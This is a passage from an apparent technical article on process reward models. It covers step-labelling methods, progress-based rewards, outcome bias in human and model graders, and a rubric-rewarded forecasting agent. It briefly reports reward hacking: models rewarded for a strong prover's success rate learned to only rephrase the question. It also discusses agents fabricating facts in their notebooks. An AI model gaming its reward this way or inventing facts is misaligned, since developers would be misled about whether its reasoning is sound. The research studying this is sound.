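| 3. Also, $(x+y)(x-y) = 133$ | Yes | 60% | +30 |
| 4. Since $133 = 7 \times 19$, $x+y = 7$ and $x-y = 19$ | No | 85% | +25 |
| 5. So $x = 13$ and $y = -6$, and the sum is $169 + 36 = 205$ | Follows from step 4 | 100% | +15 |

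Step 2 is valid but doesn't help solve the problem, so it scores full marks for correctness but loses points for progress. Step 4 swaps the two factors, which is wrong because $x+y$ must be larger than $x-y$ when $y$ is positive. The mistake only changes the sign of $y$, which squaring removes, so the answer, 205, is still right. A grader that scores the chance of success would therefore rate this wrong step above all three sound steps before it.

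Labeling steps for correctness also requires a rule for the steps after a mistake. Lightman and colleagues had their annotators stop at the first mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts every step after an error as wrong. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead count a solution as valid again once a later step has fixed the error.

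Progress is harder to measure when an agent uses tools. In maths, nothing happens between steps, so progress is the change in the chance of success. But if the shop's agent checks the stock and learns that the lamp has sold out, its chance of success falls even though checking was right. To keep this luck out of the score, the developer has to average over the replies the tool might have given.

Some graders predict both a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer, as separate outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes two such graders, BiRM and DuaShepherd.

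### Labels from people

People can judge correctness directly, but it takes them a long time. Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset has 800,000 labels but covers only about 12,000 problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM*. Harder problems also need annotators with more expertise. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a set of step-by-step judgements on AI solutions to open-ended frontier maths problems. Most of its annotators had advanced degrees in mathematics, and all had official solutions to consult. Each annotation went through three rounds of review, and the whole process took more than 500 hours.

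Human labels can also go out of date. The solutions in PRM800K came from a version of GPT-4, and other models may make different mistakes. The annotators stopped at the first error, so the labels provide little information about how a model recovers from one.

### Counting successes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a model that they call a completer. To label a step, the completer finishes the solution from that point $N$ times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If $k$ of the $N$ answers are right, the step's label is

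$$\text{soft: } \frac{k}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } 1 \text{ if } k \ge 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

They used eight continuations per step and trained a PRM on the hard labels. Reinforcement learning with the PRM's scores as rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the MATH problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Using rewards from an outcome reward model instead raised it to 31.3%.

The method needs no human labels, but it needs a lot of computation. A ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search for the first error. The completer starts from the middle step. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first half. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16. But the search treats a single success as proof that every step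 up to that point was right.

That assumption is the weak point of counted labels, because each continuation is an outcome. If continuations from a step succeed with probability $p$, the hard label calls the step good with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Compare a flawed step from which the completer recovers 30% of the time with a sound step on a hard problem, from which it succeeds only 5% of the time:

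| Continuations | Flawed step called good | Sound step called bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95% |
| 4 | 76% | 81% |
| 8 | 94% | 66% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 4% |

The sound step gets a bad label by chance, because eight continuations will often all fail when only one in 20 succeeds. More continuations would fix that label, but they would also make the flawed step more likely to be labeled good, because the completer can recover from the mistake. Soft labels don't solve the problem either. With enough continuations, they would settle at 0.30 for the flawed step and 0.05 for the sound one, so any threshold that accepts the sound step also accepts the flawed one.

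*Math-Shepherd* compared hard labels with hand-made labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. The two agreed 86% of the time when the hard labels were based on four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, which the paper attributes to flawed steps getting good labels.

The labels are less accurate on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found that they matched only 61–67% of the time. Bigger completers weren't reliably better. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a maths model with 1.5 billion. This may be because a stronger completer fails less often after sound steps but also recovers more often from flawed ones.

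### The Qwen team's lessons

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much these errors matter for a trained grader. They labelled each step in 860,000 solutions in two ways, by counting how many of eight continuations succeeded and by asking a 72-billion-parameter model to judge the step. They trained one grader on each set of labels and a third on the human labels in PRM800K.

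They then tested the graders on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a grader can't do well by always giving the same answer. In a separate test, each grader chose the best of eight solutions, and the researchers checked only the chosen solution's final answer.

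| Source of step labels | Solutions | F1, all of ProcessBench | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest problems | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting successes | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Counted labels worked best on easy problems and worst on hard ones, as we would expect from the arithmetic above. On a set of olympiad problems, the grader trained on counted labels reported an error in 59% of the entirely correct solutions, compared with 13% for the grader trained on human labels.

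The best-of-eight results have the opposite order, though the differences are small and none of the three graders beat a majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues explain that solutions often reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and that the test gives graders no credit for rejecting them. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. A grader trained on the counted labels from *Math-Shepherd* found the error in an average of 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. A developer who compares PRMs only by the final answers they select could therefore pick the one that is worst at judging steps.

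The team also found that several published PRMs behave much like outcome reward models. In more than 40% of solutions, these PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer. Graders commonly multiply the step scores or take the lowest, so the lowest-scored step has the most influence on which solution they select.

How to combine the scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But if each score is the chance of eventual success, multiplying them counts the same doubt many times. A solution with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps would get a score of 0.35, although its chance of being right is 0.9. The last score alone is a better guide, and for graders trained on counted labels, it selected right answers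 more often than the product or the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more successes out of eight for a good label, and performance fell as the threshold rose. In the example above, requiring two successes instead of one lowers the chance that the flawed step gets a good label from 94% to 74%, but raises the chance that the sound step gets a bad one from 66% to 94%.

### Cleaning up counted labels

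Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping a solution only if the model judge and the counted successes put the first error in the same place. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a grader trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000. The team's final 7-billion-parameter grader, trained on 1.5 million solutions that passed this filter, scored 73.5. On filtered data, hard labels did much better than soft ones, possibly because a soft label gives a correct step less than full marks whenever a continuation fails.

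*Athena* filters step labels by checking whether a weak completer and a strong one agree. In a small test on 50 problems from PRM800K, 78.2% of the weak completer's labels were right, as were 83.4% of the strong one's and 94.1% of those on which the two agreed. Success by even the weak completer is good evidence that the steps so far were sound, and failure by even the strong one is good evidence that they weren't.

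The filter discards most of the difficult cases. Suppose a strong completer recovers from a flawed step 30% of the time and a weak one 2% of the time. With eight continuations each, their labels differ 81% of the time, and the filter removes the step from the training data. Both labels are wrongly "good" 14% of the time and correctly "bad" only 5% of the time. The grader therefore trains on few examples of mistakes that a capable model can fix.

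*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tries to correct these cases instead of discarding them. A judge model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it explicitly fixes the step in question. If so, that success no longer counts in the step's favour. This raised label accuracy to between 67% and 71%, depending on the completer and the judge.

A judge can't correct the opposite error in the same way, because a failed continuation gives no evidence about whether the earlier step was sound. For these cases, the method trains a grader on the corrected labels, replaces any label that differs sharply from the grader's score, and trains again. The grader's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining. The retraining assumes that the label is usually wrong when it differs sharply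 from the grader's score, so it could reinforce a mistake that the first grader had learned.

Developers can also be more selective about which labelled solutions they train on. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 565,000 solutions to problems with images, in which a step counted as good if any of 16 continuations succeeded. Only 3.6% of the steps were labelled bad. Li and colleagues favoured solutions that contained both good and bad steps and whose good steps had high success rates. A tenth of the data, chosen this way, trained a grader as well as the full set did. Choosing the solutions with the lowest success rates worked less well, because many of their "good" steps had only one or two successful continuations.

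A model's repeated judgments can label steps without any counting of successes. Rahman and colleagues had a model check each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer and took a majority vote on every step. A grader trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a model that saw the answer. They argue that seeing the answer biased the labels towards the outcome. But labels from a single check without the answer gave only 63.9, so voting may explain the whole lead.

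### Learning step scores from final answers

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses no step labels and no continuations. It assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong, and trains a grader to give each point in the solution a probability, $p_t$, that an error has already occurred. The training code then combines these into one prediction for the whole solution,

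$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_t p_t\, e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_t e^{p_t/\alpha}}$$

and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the highest probabilities dominate. For three points with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, $\hat{p}$ is 0.87 when $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.52 when $\alpha = 1$. Taking only the highest probability would match the assumption more closely, but a grader trained that way soon gave meaningful scores only at the end of a solution and so became an outcome reward model. The formula gives every step some weight, which forces the grader to assess the earlier steps too.

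With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for counted labels on the same solutions. Both scores are well below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human labels with the same base model.

Another experiment may explain why the gap remains. The researchers reduced the human step labels for each solution to a single verdict on whether it contained any error. A grader trained on these verdicts almost matched one trained on all the step labels. So a grader can learn to locate errors from a verdict on the whole solution, if that verdict is accurate. Checking the final answer often gives an inaccurate verdict, because flawed reasoning can produce a correct answer. Luck would cause the same problem for agents. If a run failed only because the booking tool was down, training on that failure would push the grader to mark sound steps as wrong.

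Gan and colleagues combine final answers with a small number of human labels. For each step, their grader estimates a probability $b_t$ that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability $r_t$ that it repairs an earlier error. The probability $g_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,r_t, \qquad g_0 = 1$$

If a step has an 80% chance of breaking a solution that was certainly valid, $g$ falls to 0.2. If the next step has a 70% chance of repairing a broken solution and a 5% chance of breaking a valid one, $g$ rises to 0.75. Human labels train the grader at individual steps, and final answers train it at the end of the solution. Because the last value of $g$ depends on all the earlier ones, training on the final answer also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps.

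One grader was trained on a fifth of PRM800K and on three solutions with only a final verdict for every solution with human step labels. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 when trained on the step labels alone and 56.2 when trained on the final verdicts alone.

They also used it to train a model with GRPO, applying its step scores only to groups in which every answer was wrong. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for GRPO alone. Nearly all of that gain came from one short competition, AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five tests the two models were within 1.3 points of each other. Using step scores from a standard PRM trained on the human labels gave an average of 59.0%, lower than GRPO alone.

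### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that step scores used for search or training shouldn't measure correctness at all. These scores are meant to help a model reach more right answers, and it may need to take trivial or even wrong steps to get there.

They also object to using the chance of success as the score, because it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. This matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. In one of their examples, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 points from a strong position and drops a step that raises it by 20 points from a weaker one. Scoring progress as well would help keep the second step.

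Scoring progress also works better on the earlier examples. If a flawed step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 30%, it scores −30 points, even though its hard label would usually be "good". If a sound step on a hard problem leaves the chance unchanged at 5%, it scores zero, so it isn't penalized.

For training, Setlur and colleagues add progress to the outcome reward. The push towards each step is multiplied by

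$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + w\,A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\mu$ is the model that measures progress, which they call the prover, and $w$ sets the weight of the progress term. The prover has to be a different model. If $\mu$ were the same as $\pi$, the expression would equal $(1+w)\,Q^{\pi} - w\,V^{\pi}$. The last term is only a baseline, so what remains is the ordinary outcome-based update, made larger.

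The progress term must also count only the progress made in that step. If the training code also credited each step with all later progress, the intermediate chances of success would cancel, as they do in the split into skill and luck, leaving only an outcome reward with a baseline.

A prover's success rate doesn't separate good steps from bad ones if the prover is so weak that it fails after any step or so strong that it succeeds after any step. Suppose the model in training succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 15% after another, a gap of 10 points. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps a right answer if there is one would succeed 19% and 48% of the time, which widens the gap to 29 points. With 32 attempts, the rates are 81% and 99%, and the gap shrinks to 19 points. In the researchers' search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, four attempts worked better than two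 or 32. The steps that help the prover also have to be roughly the same ones that help the model in training, or the two parts of the reward will conflict.

Models rewarded for a strong prover's chance of success, instead of its progress, learned to only rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so each one earned a high score. A progress reward gives no credit for a step that only restates the question.

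In reinforcement learning on the MATH problems, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy by about 7 points for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and required a fifth to a sixth as much training data. The trained models also solved some problems the original model had failed in 256 attempts. The better prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, although the models in training soon outperformed it.

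Progress is harder to measure than the chance of success because it is the difference between two estimates. Distinguishing a 55% chance from a 45% chance by two standard errors takes about 200 continuations from each point. Setlur and colleagues address this by training a grader to predict progress, which can pool evidence from many similar steps. They found it better to use a small budget for continuations to cover more solutions, and a larger budget to run more continuations from each step.

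In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a later development of this idea called StepWiser, a grader that explains its judgement of each step in writing. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with labels based on the relative change in the success rate. But Liu and colleagues find that step rewards have a clearer advantage in selecting solutions than in training models, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

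A progress score still doesn't measure whether a step is sound. In the example with the two squares, the wrong factor assignment scores +25 points and the valid but useless square root scores −10. A developer who wants the agent's reasoning to be right, as well as its answers, needs labels from someone or something that has read the steps.

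## Grading steps without being swayed by the result

A grader who reads an agent's steps can catch mistakes that the result hides, but only if knowing the result doesn't change how the grader judges the steps. Someone who knows that the lamp never shipped may look harder for a fault in the stock check, or mark it down even if it was sound. The step scores then partly reflect luck, which the developer was trying to remove. Psychologists have measured this tendency in people since the 1980s. There is much less evidence about language models, which developers often use as graders.

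### How far results sway people

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student rated this decision twice, far apart in the questionnaire. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

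Students gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect of the outcome.

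The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

Medical cases leave some doubt about what the physician knew, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the choice of the sure $200 higher when they learned that the gamble would have lost.

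In the last experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was a mistake after a red card, which suggested that the mystery deck was mostly red, and sensible after a black one. But the students trusted the classmate more after the mistaken switch when it won than after the sensible switch when it lost. When the classmate won with two red cards, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost with two black cards, three became more willing and 12 less.

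Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could keep two ratings consistent. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), which are large for psychology. The study used only one scenario. Because everyone learned the outcome, we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

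Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64, though only 44 people gave that answer and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, with average answers between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. For them, rating the decision by its result was a considered view. A developer who hires people to grade steps can't assume that they share the decision analyst's idea of a good decision, and the earlier students' results suggest that explaining it to them won't be enough.

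### When the result is evidence

Baron and Hershey themselves give the strongest defence of using results. A judge who knows less than the decision maker can treat the result as a clue, which they note is especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators.

Graders of agents often know less than the agent did. Runs are long, so the grader may get only a summary, or the tool calls without the reasoning between them. Suppose a grader sees only the shop agent's closing message, which doesn't mention whether it checked the stock. By Bayes' rule,

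$$\frac{P(\text{checked} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{skipped} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{checked})}{P(\text{skipped})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{checked})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{skipped})}$$

If the agent checks in half of its runs, the first ratio on the right is 1. A failed shipment makes the second ratio 0.2/0.4, so the probability that the agent checked falls from 50% to 33%. A successful shipment makes it 0.8/0.6, and the probability rises to 57%. A grader who can't tell whether the agent checked is therefore right to give the failed run a lower score. But if the grader can see the stock check in the log, the probability is 100% whatever the result, so marking the agent down for a failed shipment is outcome bias.

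The rule also limits how much a poorly informed grader should react to the result. Here the result justifies a drop of 17 percentage points, so a grader who concludes from one failure that the agent must have skipped the check is overreacting badly. Giving the grader the missing part of the log is better than relying on either inference.

Many graders have the whole log but read it imperfectly. A failure is then a sensible reason to reread the log, but rereading only the failures makes the grades depend on luck again. Baron and Hershey remark that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A grader that rereads only failed runs will most often miss the mistakes in successful runs, which an outcome reward doesn't penalize either. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the wrong colour of lamp but still ships the right one 95% of the time. If the grader finds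 this mistake in 90% of the failed runs and 50% of the successful ones, it will catch the mistake only 52% of the time overall.

A grader could score every step before learning the result. It could then reread the log knowing the result, and change a score only if it can point to something it had overlooked. If the grader rereads a random sample of successful runs in the same way, the developer can see how many mistakes it misses in them.

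The harm done by a grader that is swayed by the result depends on the form of its bias. If it adds 0.2 to the score of every step in a successful run, it effectively mixes a small outcome reward into the process reward. This adds noise, but the part due to luck averages out over many runs. A grader that overlooks flaws in successful runs does more harm, because flawed reasoning that usually works will then score highly under both outcome and process rewards.

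### Holding people to their process or their results

Organizations face a similar choice when they decide what to hold staff accountable for. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that governments ask intelligence agencies to predict events that may be inherently unpredictable, then blame them for both false alarms and missed warnings. They argue that this blame encourages symbolic gestures more than real reform, and that the agencies' critics should agree on measures of accuracy.

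Earlier research had suggested that holding people accountable for outcomes tends to make their judgement worse. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this over a longer period. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to conditions that included process accountability, outcome accountability and a control group. They found outcome accountability had long-term benefits in uncertain, changing environments.

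This is consistent with the experiments on outcome bias. Participants in the heart case judged one decision by one result, while ten months of forecasting produces many results, so much of the luck can average out. When results depend mostly on chance, the benefit may disappear. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse, although certain types of accountability helped in some contexts.

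In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), Patil, Tetlock and Mellers study how process and outcome accountability affect two opposite errors: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. Agents can make both errors. An agent that earns points for stock checks may needlessly check the stock of a digital gift card, and one that earns points only for shipments may skip a precaution that rarely matters.

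The comparison with people is limited. A forecaster who knows she will be judged on accuracy can change how she works before the first result arrives, whereas an agent in training usually changes only after the rewards come in, and only in the direction those rewards happen to push it.

### Whether model judges share the bias

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a language model gives the same agent step a higher score after learning that the run succeeded. Broad surveys of bias do not address this question. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, but outcome bias was not one of the eight.

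Research on model judges comes closer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists "fallacy oversight" among judges' biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which applies the list to newer judges, describes this bias as ignoring logical errors in the steps and considering only whether the final result is correct. In a successful run, that would look just like outcome bias, but a judge can also miss an error because it is hard to spot. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to show the judge the same steps with different results.

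Other experiments concern hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. This can contribute to outcome bias, since a judge who thinks the agent should have foreseen an outage will blame it for the failure. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, ran psychology experiments on language models. Nakayashiki reports that in one of these experiments, on legal responsibility, hindsight affected the models much more than it affects people. Those models are now several generations old.

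Nakayashiki's own experiment, described earlier, is the closest test on recent models, although it measures tool choice rather than grading. Each model read a lesson about a chance failure of the better tool, then chose which tool to use. The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong". The table shows how often the six models with the clearest effect chose the worse tool after reading a lesson. When these models read an irrelevant note instead, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 4.3% of the time and the other five never did.

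| Model | Ordinary lesson | Same instruction for success and failure | Lesson judging only what was known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

Good luck had almost no effect. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The ordinary instruction after a failure asks for recovery procedures, which may lead the writer to recommend a change even when none is needed. This would fit the lower rates with the shared instruction, which let the model answer that nothing needed to change, but Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation separately.

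The last column matters most for grading. Asking a model to judge a decision only by what was known beforehand removed the effect in Gemini 3.8 Flash but did not change it in Mistral Large 4. Developers therefore can't assume that a similar sentence in a judge's prompt will work.

To test whether a particular judge is swayed by the result, a developer can simply take a few hundred logged runs and make three copies of each, one ending in success, one ending in failure and one with no ending. The judge then scores the same earlier step in all three copies. The copy with no ending provides a baseline, which the heart-operation studies lacked. If the difference between two copies' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 200 runs will measure the average bias with a standard error of about 0.02.

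Hiding the result from the judge is more reliable than telling it to ignore the result, but deleting the last line of the log isn't enough, because the booking tool's error message also reveals the failure. To score the stock check fairly, the judge should see the log only up to the point where the agent decided to make that check. Scoring every step this way means giving the judge a longer portion of the log each time, which can take a lot of compute for long runs.

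### A rubric that never sees the result

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained on step scores that are given without regard to the result. The agent searches the web and states the probability of a future event. At points it chooses, the agent writes what it has learned into a notebook. The software then deletes the raw search results and restarts the agent with only the question and the notebook. The restarts divide each run into segments, and another model, GLM-5.2, scores each segment.

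The judge's instructions forbid it to guess how the event turned out or to make its own forecast. It scores five aspects of the segment:

| Part of the rubric | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, and stopping when the results repeat themselves |
| Evidence | Relying on identifiable, current and independent sources |
| Inference | Keeping facts apart from assumptions, and considering the main competing scenario |
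| Probability | Having a defensible basis for the number, and changing it in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Recording support, conflict and uncertainty in the notebook without inventing anything |

Each part has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. With $x_{k,d,j}$ for the points that segment $k$ gets on criterion $j$ of part $d$, the score is

$$U_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d}\frac{x_{k,d,1}+x_{k,d,2}+x_{k,d,3}}{6}$$

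so a segment that gets 22 of the 30 possible points scores 0.73. A hard gate, $G_k$, then overrides the score if the judge finds a serious violation:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} U_k & \text{if } G_k = 1 \text{ (no violation)} \\ -1 & \text{if } G_k = 0 \end{cases}$$

The violations are fabricating facts, distorting the notebook, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked answer, and giving invalid probabilities. A thorough segment with one invented statistic scores lower than the least thorough segment with no violations.

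The gate can also shrink the differences between the other scores' advantages. Suppose that four scores in a GRPO group are 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The best gets an advantage of +1.34 and the second best +0.45. If the lowest score is −1 instead, these become +0.64 and +0.58, so training hardly distinguishes good work from slightly better work. Putting this much weight on fabrication may be right while the agent still invents facts, but it makes a false positive from the judge harmful.

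Unlike outcome rewards, the rubric doesn't require waiting for the event to be decided. Chai and colleagues trained on questions that were still open, which also meant the agent couldn't find the answers online.

However, the judge lacks some of the information the agent had. It receives only one segment and the notebook that segment started with, and it is instructed to accept the notebook as valid and not to treat missing sources as a sign of fabrication. If the judge misses an invented fact in the first segment, later segments can build on it without penalty. Baron and Hershey's defence of outcomes applies here, because a series of badly wrong forecasts would be some evidence that the notebooks contained errors.

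### Did flawed runs forecast any worse?

To support the case for a rubric, Chai and colleagues hand-checked 150 runs by advanced agents on 30 open Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported jumps in probability. The agents predicted the correct outcome about as often in runs with errors as in runs without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal errors in the process.

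The data are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. Even if all 150 runs were independent and half contained errors, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because several runs shared each question, so luck in how it turned out affected them all. Accuracy is also a crude measure. Forecasts of 55% and 95% both count as correct if the event happens, so an error that shifts the probability without crossing 50% doesn't affect accuracy.

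Another possibility is that many of these errors do little harm to forecasts. Penalizing them would then make the agent's research more careful and easier to check without making its forecasts more accurate. Telling the two explanations apart would take many more questions and a score that uses the full probability.

### When step scores reduce noise

Chai and colleagues also prove that an ideal rubric gives less noisy updates than an outcome reward. Let $R$ be the final reward, $V_k$ the reward expected just before segment $k$, and $u_k$ the total push towards the actions in that segment. The two updates are

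$$g_k^{\text{outcome}} = u_k\,(R - V_k), \qquad g_k^{\text{rubric}} = u_k\,(V_{k+1} - V_k)$$

The ideal rubric scores a segment by how much it changed the expected final reward. Whatever happens after the segment averages to zero, so both updates have the same average, and

$$\text{Var}(g_k^{\text{rubric}}) = \text{Var}(g_k^{\text{outcome}}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert u_k \rVert^2\,\text{Var}(R \mid \text{history through segment } k)\right]$$

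Subtracting this term removes the noise from later events but not the luck within the segment, such as a search that happens to turn up the key document.

For an imperfect rubric, let $b_k$ be a limit on the typical (root-mean-square) error that its scores introduce into the update. A single update is then closer to the correct average than an outcome-based one if

$$b_k < \sqrt{\text{Var}(g_k^{\text{outcome}})} - \sqrt{\text{Var}(g_k^{\text{rubric}})}$$

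This condition is easier to satisfy than it looks. The lamp agent checks the stock half the time. If the push is +1 for checking and −1 for skipping, the outcome update averages +0.1 with a variance of 0.20. An ideal step score is +0.1 for checking and −0.1 for skipping, so its update is always exactly +0.1. The condition then allows an error of up to $\sqrt{0.20}$, or about 0.45. A rubric that reversed these scores, giving −0.1 for checking and +0.1 for skipping, would have an error of only 0.2, well within the limit, but it would train the agent to skip the check every time.

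The condition applies to a single update, but training averages many. After $n$ runs, the squared error of the outcome update is about $0.20/n$, while that of the backwards rubric stays at 0.04, so the outcome reward is more accurate from six runs onward. In long training, a rubric's consistent mistakes matter more than its lower noise, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those mistakes are small enough to be harmless.

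Chai and colleagues do not show that their rubric is close to the ideal one, which would score a step by how much it changes the expected reward. They describe that as a theoretical target, and their rubric measures the quality of research instead. If flawed runs produce forecasts as accurate as those from clean runs, the ideal score for avoiding those flaws would be near zero, but the rubric gives a large reward for avoiding them.

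### Scores before and after training

The researchers started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate runs that had passed a check for fabricated facts, whether or not the forecasts were correct. They then trained it with rubric rewards on 680 questions, using PPO for one version and GRPO for another. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

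| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket questions, 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with the notebook | Not measured | 0.193 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric rewards, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric rewards, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5, without the notebook | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market prices | Not reported | 0.134 |

On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the rubric rewards. The notebook lowered the score by 0.028, imitation by a further 0.031, and PPO with the rubric by 0.015. That last difference could easily be chance on 126 questions, and the number of events called correctly fell by one. On ForecastBench, PPO with the rubric lowered the score by more, 0.041. But GRPO lowered it by only 0.016 with the same rubric and questions, so much of the PPO gain comes from the training method or chance.

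The strongest sign of better judgement is that the PPO version made 26 Polymarket forecasts with above 90% confidence, and all 26 were correct. The untrained model made such forecasts about as often, so the PPO version had not simply become more cautious.

Some of the gain may come from learning to consult market prices, which the agents could look up and which the rubric gives credit for using as an anchor. Consulting the market is good practice for a forecaster, but it doesn't show that the agents reason better on their own. In one of the paper's examples, an agent first gave a 4% chance that a television episode would include the word "leprechaun". It raised its forecast to 94% after finding that a central character was half leprechaun and seeing a high market price.

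Chai and colleagues also trained versions without the notebook, giving one rubric score to the whole run. On the Polymarket questions, PPO then did worse than no training at all. These versions also skipped the imitation stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring each segment.

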